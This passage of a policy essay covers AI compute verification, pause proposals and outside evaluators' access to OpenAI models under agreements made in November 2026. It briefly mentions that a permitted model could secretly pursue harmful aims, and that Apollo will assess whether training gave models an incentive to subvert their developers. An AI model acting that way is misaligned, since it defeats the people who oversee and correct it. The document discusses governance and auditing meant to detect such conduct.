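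Some researchers would go further and build the restriction into hardware. The Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a working paper from October 2026 in which more than two dozen researchers propose halting production of chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years. Manufacturers would instead make chips that run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones.

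Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not call it useless or argue for an immediate rush into training verification. Although training verification is probably more technically demanding, it would allow some training to continue, while inference-only verification is designed for a pause.

A pause on training may also leave dangerous models in use. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, which asks whether cryptography could help verify that computers run only inference, acknowledges this problem. People could use a permitted model for cyberattacks or biological terrorism, or the model itself could secretly pursue harmful aims. Verifying that a computer runs only this model would not prevent either.

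*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes starting with a different kind of record, in which companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI development, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any restriction short of switching off the computers depends on these reports, because a company could otherwise break the rules on machines that nobody monitors.

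These accounts could also help an auditor who already has a training transcript. If a company used far more computing time than the declared run required, the auditor could ask for records of the remaining work. A few undeclared batches would add too little computing time to be noticed.

Checking inference seems the more practical way to start if the goal is a quick and complete pause. The estimates for Plan A's technology are shorter than the 36 months estimated for a proof of concept in zero-knowledge training verification, though neither estimate has much evidence behind it yet. But inference-only checks would not help a regulator determine what data went into an existing model, and an agreement that permits limited training would need a way to check that training too.

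David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not yet ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training now would probably require governments to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, they could turn the machines back on for permitted work.

### What outside evaluators receive now

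Governments could also send auditors into AI companies without waiting for new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the main developers. At the end of 2026, auditors had considerably less access, though some evaluators had begun to receive snapshots and training records.

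On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluators receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and internal documentation, depending on what each assessment needs. They can also speak to the researchers and engineers responsible.

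For its part of the programme, Apollo places a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The first stage of this work covers selected public and unreleased models, selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. OpenAI also provides computing power for independent tests. Apollo will use this material to assess whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, with a focus on monitoring and debugging training runs.

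This access is enough for some checks that use only snapshots. With suitable data and checkpoints, an evaluator could run a memorisation test or look for the first snapshot that shows a behaviour. Replaying a segment would also require the optimiser state, the data order and the exact software settings, and OpenAI does not mention the first two in its description. Because OpenAI provides only selected checkpoints, an evaluator would also need an earlier commitment to confirm that they belong to the declared run.

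Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The public may therefore learn that an evaluator had too little evidence, even if the public cannot see that evidence.

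thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay of 30 November that American law should require companies to give independent assessors access at that level. He also proposed mandatory audits by government agencies or licensed independent organisations. If such a law gave auditors the right to inspect complete training transcripts and replay segments, they would no longer depend on a company's choice of which checkpoints to show them.
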